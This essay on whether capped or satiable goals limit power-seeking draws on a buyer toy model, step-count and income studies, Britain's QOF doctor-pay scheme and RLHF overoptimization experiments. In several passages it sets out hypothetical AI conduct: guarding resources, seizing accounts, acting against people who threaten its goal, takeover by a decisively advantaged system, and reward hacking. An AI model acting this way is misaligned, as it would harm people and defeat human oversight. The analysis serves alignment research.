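Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version. Suppose that swapping the labels of outcomes can turn one set of options, A, into n separate parts of another set, B. Then for any utility function, the relabelled versions that make a satisficer more likely to choose from B than from A outnumber those that do the reverse by at least n to one. Turner and Tadepalli count an action as power-seeking if it keeps many possibilities open, and such actions usually lead to the larger set. The same result holds for an agent that picks at random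 among tied best options, as the buyer with a capped proxy might. It also holds for a quantilizer that starts by treating all options as equally likely, but not necessarily for one that starts from ordinary human behaviour.

Counting relabelled goals doesn't tell us how often designers would give an agent a goal from the dangerous majority. A Pac-Man player that earns 1 point for meeting the ghost and nothing for either fruit will meet the ghost every time if t = 1, so a designer who knows which outcome to reward can get it. Likewise, the theorem still applies when there is a resource price, but the price may select one of the minority of goals that lead an agent to leave resources alone. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, objects to the wider argument that AI systems will seek power because power is useful for many different goals. In Bostrom's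 version of that argument, some means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals. This claim doesn't by itself predict behaviour. Every extra unit of money raises the diving club's buyer's chance of success, but with a price of 0.01 the buyer doesn't want more than 6.7.

### Guarding what the agent already has

Some goals require a state to last. A buyer whose reward depends on the club still having four canisters next year has a reason to protect them from thieves, rust and members who want to sell them. In the red car example from *If Anyone Builds It*, the AI could also build defences around the car so that nobody could ever paint it blue. An AI that wanted to keep a single thing safe until the end of time might gather matter from across the universe in case distant aliens arrived millions of years later.

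The strength of this motive depends on how much the agent cares about later years. Suppose that the buyer earns 1 point for every year in which the club has its four canisters, including the present one, and that the club can't replace them once they are lost. The buyer can spend g units, once, on a stronger shed. The probability of losing the canisters in any year is 0.1/g, so it is 10 per cent with one unit, the minimum, and 5 per cent with two. If each year counts for γ times as much as the year before, the expected score is

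1 / (1 − γ + 0.1γ/g).

The table shows how much the buyer spends on the shed at a price of 0.01 per unit.

| Years that count | Units spent on the shed |
|---|---|
| This year only | 1 |
| This year and next, equally | 3.2 |
| Ten years, equally | 21 |
| All years, each worth half the one before | 4.4 |
| All years, each worth 0.9 of the one before | 29 |
| All years, each worth 0.99 of the one before | 305 |
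| All years, equally | No limit |

A buyer who discounts later years by 1 per cent a year spends about seventy times as much as one who halves their weight each year, but both amounts still depend on the price. If the shed cost the buyer nothing, every buyer in the table except the one who cares only about this year would put all the spare money into it. A discount rate reduces the gain from guarding but not to zero, just as certainty did when the buyer ordered extra canisters.

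In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one reply considered a satisficer that must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold. Once it reached the threshold, it could blind itself or turn itself off, because its expected utility could not fall if no new information arrived. Whether that would count as a success depends on what people wanted the agent to do.

Setting an end date is a more direct way to limit guarding. Arbital's *AI alignment* page, part of an online guide to the field, suggests giving the first very capable AI systems only tasks that are bounded in space and time and that bounded effort can complete. *Paperclips broad and narrow scope goals* discusses the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's example of a system whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gallow argues that the system would gain nothing by hoarding resources, since this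 would only delay the milk. The essay replies that after delivering the milk, the system could turn the Earth into computers to confirm the delivery. If the order were for milk within ten minutes, the system would have no reason to do this, because by the end of the ten minutes it has either succeeded or failed.

This works because checking is useful only while the agent can still correct a mistake. After the deadline, discovering that the carton was empty can't change the result. Before the deadline, the agent has just as much reason to use everything it can reach, and a fast system might reach a lot in ten minutes. The deadline also doesn't require the agent to clean up. Machines it built to check the carton, or a helper it hired, might keep working after it has stopped caring about them.

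The essay argues that a repeated goal, such as making exactly ten million paperclips every year, can also be safe. Taking over the Earth to check this year's count could cause a geological disaster, anger a God who might exist, or provoke people to resist, and any of these could stop production next year. The essay judges each to be more likely than a miscount after thousands of recounts. However, that comparison covers only the agent's motive to check its count. The agent also has a reason to guard its factory for next year's production, as in the table. If people are the main danger to the factory, the prospect of their resistance could be a reason to act against them as well as a reason to leave them alone.

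### One open-ended goal

Suppose now that the supplier is reliable again and nothing needs guarding, but the buyer has a slight fondness for brass fittings. The buyer's objective is

min(x, 4) + 0.001z,

where z is the money spent on fittings, which the members don't want. Each of the first four canisters is worth a thousand times as much to the buyer as a unit of fittings. After that, canisters are worth nothing and fittings still add 0.001, so all six spare units go to fittings. The members end with 16, the same as when the buyer maximized the number of canisters.

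The weight on fittings could be a million times smaller without affecting this result, because the buyer compares fittings only with the other uses of the money under the same objective. A resource price above 0.001 per unit would stop the buyer at four canisters, but with any lower price the buyer would still spend everything. The club must therefore know how much weight the buyer puts on fittings, or at least set a price above the largest weight possible. The weight doesn't have to be constant. If the last term is 0.001 log(1 + z), a price of 0.0005 would stop the buyer after one unit, while at a price of 0.0001 the buyer would spend all six.

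If the supplier's deliveries are also uncertain, the fittings limit how much the buyer spends on making sure enough canisters arrive. A buyer who earns 1 point for at least four canisters and 0.001 for each unit of fittings spends about 7.5 on canisters and the other 2.5 on fittings. Opportunity cost stops the buyer from endlessly adding canisters, as it stops people from endlessly checking their own work, but none of the money goes to the members.

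If Anyone Builds It adds that the more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one is hard or impossible to satisfy. If each want had an independent 5 per cent chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one was would be 40 per cent with ten wants and 92 per cent with fifty. Independence is a strong assumption, because wants produced by the same training might all be satiable or all open-ended. A want can also be open-ended in principle but too expensive to pursue if resources have a price.

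Adding a small want to the agent's objective also helps people if the want is for something they need. Suppose the buyer's objective has a further term, 0.002 min(y, 3), where y is the money left in everything else. The buyer would rather leave the first three units there than spend them on fittings, so three units go to everything else and three to fittings. The members end with 22 instead of 16. A weak, satiable concern can therefore protect some resources from an open-ended goal if its weight per unit is greater than the goal's.

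### When the agent has enough

An agent that can be completely satisfied may still do harm. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI might need a solar system or a galaxy to be satisfied, so this limit would do little to protect the people living there. The AI might see people as competitors for those resources or as a threat, especially since they could build a rival superintelligence. Even if it did not, it would start on Earth, and the easiest way to get the resources of several solar systems would be to extract Earth's first. The AI could reach its goal without killing anyone, but it would have no reason to make the extra effort.

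They compare this with the way people treat chimpanzees. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered because people want land and wood, even though many people also care about chimpanzees and hardly anyone wants to exterminate them. Leaving the chimpanzees' habitat alone would have a small but nonzero cost.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* estimates that an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. For the businessman Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion, the equivalent would be $77, and the post observes that he would not hand it over just because somebody asked.

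Suppose that the AI's utility is the logarithm of its income, plus an amount w if people keep their sunlight. Giving up the light lowers the logarithm by about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the AI gives it up if w is greater than that and keeps it if w is zero. Almost any concern for people would be enough for the AI to leave them the sunlight, though it would lose more by leaving them the Earth's land and minerals. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even an AI with some wish to keep people around would be good news. The outcome then depends on exactly what the AI cares about, and satiation has little to do with it.

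A resource price discourages an AI from extracting a planet's resources when it doesn't need them. It does less for people who endanger something the AI wants to protect, because it favours whichever form of protection uses the fewest resources. The diving club's buyer might have to choose between a shed that uses five units and a complaint that uses one unit and gets a suspected thief expelled from the club. With a price on resources alone, the buyer makes the complaint, whether or not the suspect is guilty.

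A penalty on all the agent's effects on the world, rather than on its resources, would also cover the expulsion. One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* thought it would be enough to instruct the AI to make ten paperclips and then stop, without killing people or preventing the world from going on as usual, since an AI able to understand "make ten paperclips" should be able to understand the rest. But if this instruction is a yes-or-no condition, the AI has a second thing to be sure of, and may spend resources confirming that the world is going on as usual. A penalty on each unit of disturbance avoids this, since checking would itself disturb things. But the designers would then have to say what counts as a disturbance, which is hard when they can't list everything that matters.

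A cap also protects against an agent that other people could defeat, because such an agent has little to gain from a risky bid for power. Suppose the buyer has spent seven units and has a 0.9987 chance of success. Seizing the club's accounts would make success certain if it worked, but the buyer would get nothing if it failed, so the buyer should try only if the chance of failing is below 0.0013. An uncapped buyer who expects ten canisters now and a thousand after seizing the accounts should try if the chance of failing is below 0.99.

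Another commenter on Armstrong's post made the same point, that a satisficer might avoid trying to take over the world because this would arouse opposition, and might prefer to make modest demands that people were likely to meet. This protection weakens if people threaten the agent's goal. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the members will dismiss the buyer before the canisters arrive, seizing the accounts becomes worthwhile when its chance of failing is below about 5 per cent.

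It also weakens as the agent becomes more capable. The most serious failures Bostrom describes involve an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome everybody else, according to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Such a system's chance of failing is close to zero, so even a tiny gain in certainty might be worth the attempt. Turner and Tadepalli wrote in 2022 that the agents of the time were not dangerous in this way, but only because they couldn't learn such complex sequences of actions. Their example was DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, which had failed to leave the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge under any of the reward functions they considered. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, which favours giving AI systems some of what they want, likewise describes satiation as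 "not an indefinitely scalable solution" once AI systems with unintended motives are vastly more powerful than humanity.

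## Evidence from step counts, income and capped pay for doctors

We chose the diving club's curves for convenience, so they aren't evidence of whether people reach a point where more of a good stops helping them. Walking and income are useful tests because a step count or bank balance can keep rising after the benefit stops. In British general practice, the pay itself was capped, and researchers have checked what happened to the work it didn't cover.

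### Steps and the risk of death

A step counter counts the ten-thousandth step of the day the same as the first. Paluch, Bajpai and colleagues (2022), in *Daily steps and all-cause mortality*, trace the popular goal of 10,000 steps a day to a Japanese marketing campaign. To find out how many steps are associated with a longer life, they pooled 15 studies with a total of 47,471 adults, more than half of them in the United States, with an average age of 65. Participants wore a step-counting device for a week, and researchers then followed them for a median of about seven years, during which 3,013 died.

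Each study divided its participants into four equal groups by step count and compared their death rates, adjusting for differences such as age, sex, weight, smoking and existing illness. The least active group took about 3,550 steps a day. The hazard ratio, which is a group's death rate divided by that of the least active group, was 0.60 for people taking about 5,800 steps, 0.55 at about 7,840 and 0.47 at about 10,900. The ratio therefore fell by about 0.18 per extra thousand steps between the first and second groups, but by only about 0.025 between the second and fourth.

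Paluch and colleagues also fitted a smooth curve to the results. The risk of death stopped falling at about 6,000 to 8,000 steps a day for adults aged 60 and over, and at about 8,000 to 10,000 for younger adults. The researchers suggest that the same walk takes more effort for older people, so they may need fewer steps to get a similar benefit. High step counts were not associated with a higher risk of death, so the benefit appears to level off rather than decline.

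The evidence that returns fall sharply is stronger than the evidence that they reach zero. The curve was fitted to only four groups from each study, and this type of curve is always a straight line above its highest joint, which the researchers placed at the 75th percentile of step counts. They acknowledge that choosing the joints in advance could give the curve the wrong shape. An earlier pooled analysis of seven studies found a straight line from 2,700 to 17,500 steps, although it had only three estimates above 12,500.

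Ding, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Daily steps and health outcomes in adults*, reviewed 57 studies and pooled the data from 31. The curve relating risk to daily steps bent at around 5,000 to 7,000 steps for deaths from any cause, new cases of cardiovascular disease, dementia and falls. The relationship was linear for the other outcomes, including type 2 diabetes, depressive symptoms and deaths from cancer. Ding and colleagues did not analyse age groups separately, so only the 2022 analysis shows the plateau shifting with age.

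*Association between device-measured step counts and health outcomes* (Paukkunen, 2026), an evidence summary for a Finnish clinical guideline, lists hazard ratios at different step counts. The table gives some of them, all relative to 2,000 steps a day.

| Outcome | 3,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
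| Dementia | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Falls | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Depressive symptoms | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

The risk of cardiovascular disease comes closest to levelling off as daily steps increase. The risk of death barely changes between 7,000 and 10,000 steps but then drops again, which it wouldn't do if people had reached a satiation point. The risk of falls rises between 10,000 and 12,000 steps, as it would past a bliss point, but Paukkunen rates the evidence on falls as very uncertain. Depressive symptoms decrease almost as much between 7,000 and 12,000 steps as between 2,000 and 7,000.

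Accounts of this analysis differ on whether walking more than 7,000 steps detectably lowers risk. ConsultantLive's *Walking 7000 Steps Per Day Reduces Risk of Chronic Diseases, Cognitive Decline*, a medical trade press report, says a follow-up comparison linked higher counts to lower risks for five outcomes, including death from any cause and dementia. For the other four, including diabetes and falls, the differences were not statistically significant. Paukkunen appears to disagree, reporting no statistically significant difference in risk between 7,000 steps and higher counts. But a nonsignificant difference does not show that the benefit levels off. The estimate for diabetes keeps falling, from 0.86 to 0.73, though it is based on only four studies and has a wide margin of error.

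Independent experts also interpreted the results differently in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis of daily step count*. Steven Harridge, a physiologist at King's College London, concluded that 7,000 steps are enough for most of the diseases covered and that 10,000 add little. Andrew Scott of the University of Portsmouth thought that 10,000 would usually still be better than 7,000, by a shrinking margin, and that the results fit the usual logarithmic pattern. Harridge's interpretation is close to satiation, while Scott's is diminishing returns without satiation. The two are hard to tell apart because the data include so few people at high step counts.

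Pooling data from different people also obscures the shape of individual curves. If half of a population stopped benefiting at exactly 6,000 steps and the other half at exactly 10,000, the average curve would rise at half its former slope between those two points. This would look like gradually diminishing returns, although every individual had a sharp satiation point. Because satiation points differ, a single target for everyone would be too low for some people and needlessly high for others.

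A step count also omits how fast people walk. HealthDay's *Combo of Step Count and Step Pace Tied to Lower Risk* (2026) summarizes a study of 64,743 people in UK Biobank, a large health research project, that measured each person's pace in their most active 30 minutes of the day. Compared with slow walkers who took fewer than 5,000 steps, people in the same step range who reached 80 steps a minute had a hazard ratio of 0.72. The lowest hazard ratio, 0.57, was among those who took 7,500 to 10,000 steps and reached about 100 a minute. Paluch and colleagues had found only inconsistent evidence that pace matters after accounting for total steps.

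All of these studies are observational, and illness makes people walk less. When Paluch and colleagues left out deaths in the first two years, which are the most likely to reflect an existing illness, the link between steps and survival weakened but remained. Any illness that the adjustments missed would make the first few thousand steps look more beneficial than they are, and the bend in the curve look sharper.

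Even if the health benefits of walking do level off at some step count, that would not be the point where more steps start to make a person's life worse overall. At 100 steps a minute, going from 7,000 to 10,000 steps takes half an hour, and a step count doesn't measure what else the walker could have done with that time. Katherine Owen, one of the researchers on the 2025 analysis, called the extra benefits beyond 7,000 steps "modest" in the University of Sydney's *Rethink the 10000 a day step goal study suggests* (2025). A modest benefit can still be worth half an hour to someone who enjoys walking. The studies recorded how much people chose to walk, so they can't show what someone would give up to maximize their step count.

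### Income and the top of a scale

It should be harder to have enough money than enough walking, because money buys almost anything. A person has enough money only when nothing it could buy would make them better off. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton seemed to find that many Americans had reached this point. They analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily survey, which included questions about whether people had felt particular emotions during much of the previous day. Emotional well-being rose with income and then flattened somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. A later study, *The Money Buffer Effect in China*, summarizes their result as showing that people's overall evaluation of their lives remained closely related to income, but their emotional well-being did not rise beyond $75,000.

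Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, questioned whether yes-or-no answers about the previous day reflect what people feel. He collected 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed American adults, who rated how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale. In his data, average well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

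When well-being rises in a straight line with the logarithm of income, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. Going from $20,000 to $40,000 adds as much as going from $80,000 to $160,000, although the second increase is four times as large. An extra dollar therefore adds much less well-being for a rich person than for a poor one, but it always adds some, as on the curve log(1 + x).

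A yes-or-no question can make a curve of happiness against income look flat. Suppose that happiness within each income group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that each doubling of income raises the group's average by 0.5. People answer yes to "Were you happy yesterday?" if their happiness is above a fixed cutoff. These numbers are invented and exaggerate the effect of income.

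| Income | Average happiness above the cutoff | Share who say yes | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 0.5 | 69% | – |
| $50,000 | 1.0 | 84% | 15 points |
| $100,000 | 1.5 | 93% | 9 points |
| $200,000 | 2.0 | 98% | 4 points |
| $400,000 | 2.5 | 99% | 2 points |

Average happiness rises by the same amount each time, but the share who say yes levels off as it approaches 100 per cent, because people who already say yes can become much happier without changing their answer. A researcher who saw only the third column might conclude that money stops increasing happiness at around $100,000. This is a ceiling effect, in which the measure approaches its maximum while the thing it measures is still increasing.

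In Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*,

 the two sides of the dispute reanalysed the 2021 data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as mediator. Deaton did not take part. Killingsworth and colleagues concluded that the 2010 questions could not distinguish degrees of happiness because of a ceiling effect. The questions worked better as a measure of *un*happiness, since they mainly separated people who had had a bad day from everyone else.

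The reanalysis found a plateau, but only in part of the population. The researchers compared happier and less happy people at each level of income. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, happiness in the least happy group rose with income up to $100,000 and then stopped rising. In the middle of the range it rose steadily with the logarithm of income, and in the happiest group it rose faster above $100,000 than below. *Income and emotional well-being* reports the flattening in the least happy 20 per cent. The flat and accelerating curves average out to the straight line that Killingsworth had reported.

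This also explains the earlier result. The 2010 questions were most sensitive to differences among unhappy people, whose curve flattens, and they missed the gains among happier people. A continuous scale also has a top, which could hide gains among the happiest people by flattening their curve, but their curve steepened.

Among the least happy people, happiness stops rising with income beyond a certain point, even though they don't have all the happiness they want. This may be because the unhappiness that remains at high incomes has causes that money can't fix, such as bereavement. Ramsey's Bliss covered both this case and satiation in the everyday sense, and the two have the same consequence for somebody choosing a proxy. Beyond that point, paying an unhappy person more doesn't improve their mood, and the money might do more good if spent on something else.

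The joint reanalysis reused the 2021 data, so it is not an independent confirmation. Those data cover working Americans, and NCBI's *Can money buy happiness?* (2023), which quotes the *Washington Post*, describes the finding as applying to most people earning up to $500,000. The studies also compare richer people with poorer ones, and cheerfulness may itself raise income, so they can't establish how much happier a particular person would become with a higher income, or what that person would lose by working longer hours to get it.

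### How the British scheme paid doctors

In April 2004, Britain's National Health Service began paying general practices for the quality of their care under the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF). The framework had more than 150 indicators at first, such as the share of patients with diabetes whose blood pressure was under control, and provided 20 to 25 per cent of a practice's income.

For a typical clinical indicator, a practice earned nothing until it reached a lower threshold L. Its points then rose in a straight line with the percentage of patients a who met the standard, up to an upper threshold U. If the indicator was worth P points in all, the practice earned

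P × min(1, (a − L)/(U − L))

for any a above L. Suppose that an indicator is worth 20 points and has thresholds of 40 and 90 per cent. Each extra percentage point between them earns 0.4 points. *How do individuals' health behaviours respond to an increase in the supply* gives the price of a point for an average practice in 2005–06 as £125, so each percentage point would bring in £50. A practice at 90 per cent would earn £2,500, and a practice at 97 per cent would earn exactly the same.

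This proxy is capped, but with so many indicators, a cap on one may free little effort for unpaid work. A practice that reached the top of one indicator could move on to the next, just as the diving club's buyer divided the budget among several satiable wants. The weights were also questionable. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* compared the payments for 28 indicators with their likely health benefits and found no relationship.

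Doctors could also leave patients out of the calculation if they judged a treatment unsuitable for them. In 2005, practices excluded 13 per cent of eligible patients from the indicator for flu vaccination. The rule protects patients from inappropriate treatment, but it also gives practices another way to reach a threshold. If a practice has treated 82 of its 100 patients and excludes nine of the other 18, its score rises from 82 per cent to just over 90 per cent without anyone else being treated.

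### What happened to paid and unpaid care

*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 30 studies of the scheme and combines numerical results from 11 of them. Care had already been improving before 2004, so the review compares each indicator with the level predicted by its earlier trend. The table gives the median difference in percentage points.

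| Indicators | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Payment introduced (83 indicators, 72 at three years) | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Never paid (19 indicators) | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Payment withdrawn (31 indicators) | −10.7 | −12.8 |

Care tied to doctors' pay improved quickly, and 74 of the 83 indicators were above their trend after a year. By the third year, only 40 of 72 were.

Tim Doran and colleagues published the figures for unpaid care in the *BMJ* in 2011. They followed 42 activities, 19 of them outside the scheme, in 148 English practices with about 650,000 patients. Unpaid care was on trend after one year and slightly below it after three. The shortfall was mostly in simple checks, such as recording a measurement, where the median was 4.3 points below trend. Unpaid treatments were only 0.2 points below. One possible reason is that time spent on simple unpaid checks leaves less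 of the consultation for paid ones.

Other evidence also suggests that the scheme drew attention away from what it left out. In surveys, patients reported slightly worse continuity of care, meaning how often they saw a doctor who knew them. Many practice staff told interviewers that they gave less attention to patients' own concerns and to work the scheme did not pay for. But practices also extended some paid activities, including advice on giving up smoking, to patients for whom they received no payment. By the third year, hospital admissions that good primary care can often prevent had fallen by 7.7 per cent relative to unrelated admissions, though other policies may have contributed. Deaths from the conditions the scheme covered did not fall faster than other countries' experience would predict.

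The comparison with earlier trends also has a ceiling problem, because no practice can check more than 100 per cent of its patients. Suppose a practice checks 60 per cent of its patients in one year, and each year after that also checks a fifth of the patients it missed the year before. It scores 60, 68 and 74.4 per cent in the first three years. A straight line through those scores predicts about 96 per cent in the sixth year, but the practice will reach only about 87. An analyst would find a shortfall of about 9 points even though the practice had not changed what it was doing.

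Ho and colleagues left out three-year results where the predicted level exceeded 100 per cent, but would have kept a prediction of 96 per cent. They accept that ceilings may have made the effect of payment look smaller than it was. The same distortion could make care that earned no payment look neglected if its projected trend did not allow for the ceiling, and a loss of 1.9 points is small enough for this to matter.

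### Stopping at the threshold or going past it

If practices stopped improving once they reached the payment cap, their results would bunch just above each upper threshold. The review compares results with earlier trends, not with these thresholds, so it does not show whether practices stopped there or went further. Indicators with high achievement before the scheme did improve less, with a correlation of −0.77 after one year. The cap is one possible cause, but the patients still missing at 90 per cent may also be the hardest to reach, and there is little room left on the scale. Researchers could isolate the effect of the cap by comparing indicators with different upper thresholds and checking whether improvement slows at each one.

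Ho and colleagues report that individual patients' blood pressure readings bunched at the payment target when they counted towards payment, and were systematically lower than readings at other times of the year. They regard this as gaming. A doctor with a patient just above the target might take the reading again, or round it down. But each patient's target is a pass mark, so the bunching shows how doctors respond to a pass mark, not whether a practice stops once enough patients have passed.

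There are good reasons to expect practices to overshoot. They can't know how many patients will miss an appointment, so they may aim higher to be safe, as the buyer did with an unreliable supplier. They can also send a reminder letter to every patient as easily as to 90 per cent of them, and most doctors presumably care about the remaining 10 per cent as well.

It is hard to credit the cap with keeping the loss of care the scheme did not pay for small, because doctors had other reasons to provide that care. Unlike the buyer, they want their patients to be well, and most of their income did not depend on the scheme. The scheme also raised family doctors' incomes by about a quarter, so practices had more resources and not just new reasons to reallocate them. A direct test would compare it with a similar scheme that had no upper threshold, but Britain did not run one at the same time.

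### When the payments stopped

Performance on care indicators fell when the payments ended. Many indicators lost their payments in 2014, and Scotland abandoned the whole scheme in 2016 while England kept it. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared 979 Scottish practices with 7,921 English ones. Across the 31 withdrawn indicators that Ho and colleagues reviewed, including those from Scotland, the median was 12.8 points below the expected level after three years. For complex checks, such as examining the feet of patients with diabetes, it was 46.1 points below.

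These results are easier to interpret than those from 2004, because recorded care was stable before the payments ended. Some of the fall is probably due to worse record-keeping, since doctors had less reason to write down what they did. For example, practices did not routinely record pregnancy advice for women with epilepsy before the scheme, and may have gone back to not recording it.

*Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* has a stronger design for showing that payment mattered, because payments for some checks on people with serious mental illness stopped and later returned. Uptake of weight, cholesterol and alcohol checks fell immediately when payment stopped and rose immediately when it returned. A capped payment therefore still matters after practices reach the cap. They have to earn the money again each year, so it rewards them for staying at the threshold but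 not for going beyond it.

Replacing the payments may do less harm than ending them. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, studied Tower Hamlets in east London, where practices could switch without losing money to a local scheme that promoted more holistic care. Of 36 practices, 29 switched, and the change brought a small but statistically significant reduction in performance on the national indicators.

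The withdrawal figures cover only the indicators that lost their payments. If the scheme had been taking time from other patients, doctors in Scotland should have regained some of that time after 2016. To test this, researchers would have to check whether care that had never earned incentive payments improved.

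## Experiments with bounded and capped rewards in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers can train copies of the same model with and without a cap, a direct test that the British scheme for doctors lacked. To find out whether a cap leaves slack for omitted attributes, they need to measure those attributes as well as final scores, in a setting where the rewarded and omitted attributes compete for a limited resource. Most experiments with bounded rewards measure only overall quality, so they are better evidence about the stability of training than about how an agent uses its slack.

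### Pushing a learned reward too far

Companies that build chatbots often train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect people's preferences between responses and train a reward model to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score highly with the reward model. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". Training can raise the score long after the responses have stopped improving, which researchers call overoptimization.

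Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when this happens. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model that had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used the results to train and test smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against a small reward model and scored the responses with the gold one. The gold score rose at first and later fell, as true utility did when the diving club's buyer kept purchasing canisters.

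Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against how far the language model had moved from its starting point. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same responses, and defined d as its square root. One way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, which means generating n responses and keeping the one that the small reward model scores highest. The gold score then follows

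R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on, for example, the size of the small reward model. With reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, it follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The best-of-n formula has the same shape as the hump we used for a bliss point, with its peak at d = α/(2β). The reinforcement-learning curve falls more gradually and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, compared with twice for best-of-n.

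The gold score falls in this experiment because of the small model's mistakes, not because people have too much of something, since a better response always gets a higher gold score. Some of these mistakes are random. Suppose that the small model's score is the gold score plus an independent random error, and that both are normally distributed with the same variance. Picking responses with high scores then favours good responses and lucky errors equally, so each extra point on the small model's score adds only half a point to the gold score on average. Gao and colleagues show that errors like these would slow the rise of the gold score but never reverse it, so something else must cause the fall. One possible cause is that the small model ignores a quality that gets worse as its score rises. The experiment can't confirm this, because the gold model gives each response a single score, which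 doesn't show which qualities declined.

Gao and colleagues also tried penalizing the language model for moving away from its starting point, much as a price discourages the use of a resource. Training settled at a shorter distance, but the gold score at any given distance was no better, so the penalty worked like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They also found that a language model five times larger gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more, since its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

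Those experiments used language models from the GPT-3 generation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and small models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula also accounts for the amount of preference data used to train the small model, and explains 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results. Researchers still don't know which errors in training cause overoptimization. The online edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists several candidates, including reward models that can't represent people's preferences and reward models that fit their training data too closely.

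### Holding several rewards at their useful levels

Developers often combine several reward models, each for a different aspect of a response, and must decide how to weight them. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied overoptimization in these combinations in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. Each reward model has a level past which raising its score makes the responses worse. They found that correlation between the reward models significantly affects where these levels lie.

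Correlation also makes it hard to choose the weights in advance. Suppose two scores start at 0, raising each is useful only up to 2, and training maximizes their weighted sum minus half the squared distance from the starting model. If the scores are unrelated, a weight of 2 on each brings both to 2. If they overlap, so that a step that raises one by 1 also raises the other by 0.8, the same weights bring both to 3.6, past the useful level. Weights of about 1.1 would bring both to 2.

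Moskovitz and colleagues let the weights change during training. They set a target for each score and treat the targets as constraints. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which re-implements the method, describes the aim as staying close to the starting model while the reward models reach their targets. If π is the trained model, π₀ the starting model, rᵢ the score from reward model i and θᵢ its target, we can write this as

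minimize KL(π ‖ π₀) subject to E[rᵢ] ≥ θᵢ for every i.

The weight on each score is a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the score is below its target and falls towards zero while the score is above it.

This resembles the diving club's cap with a small resource penalty, but the penalty here applies to any change from the starting model. If the starting model writes clearly and no reward model measures clarity, nothing in the training objective favours making the writing less clear once every score has reached its target. But Gao and colleagues note that very small, well-aimed changes can alter a model's behaviour substantially while adding little to the KL divergence, and so to the penalty.

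Moskovitz and colleagues report that their method keeps each reward model within its useful range and improves performance on evaluations. The overall improvement supports stopping at a target instead of maximizing, but it doesn't show whether qualities that no reward model measured also improved.

Researchers also have to find the targets. The 2025 re-implementation finds them by training a model to maximize the reward with no KL penalty and plotting its scores against those of a gold model. This requires overshooting at least once and having a better measure of quality to show where the overshoot began. Moskovitz and colleagues also propose an adaptive version that searches for the targets during a single run, but the search still needs some measure of quality other than the scores.

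No single replacement has emerged. The 2025 re-implementation replaces the original's several rule-based rewards with one learned reward model, and includes the method mainly for comparison with a newer one. *The Perfect Blend* (2024), which trains a model on many tasks at once, argues that stopping everywhere at the same point is impractical because each reward model may have its own flaws. The problem that each reward is useful up to a different level therefore remains. Lambert describes RLHF as now only one part of the training that follows a language model's initial training. A newer part rewards answers that developers can verify.

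### Putting a ceiling on the reward

Capping the reward directly is simpler. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, where they trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO. In some runs they replaced the reward r with min(r, 5) or a similar cap. Lower caps reduced the reward model's score but raised the win rate, the share of prompts on which another AI model preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's.

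The method they recommend, Preference as Reward (PAR), passes the reward through an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

1 / (1 + e^−(r − r₀)),

where r₀ is the reward model's score for a response from the starting model. A response that scores the same as the starting model's earns 0.5, one that scores 2 higher earns 0.88, and one that scores 5 higher earns 0.993. Going from 5 higher to 10 higher adds less than 0.007. The reward never reaches 1, so this is a curve with a ceiling but no satiation point.

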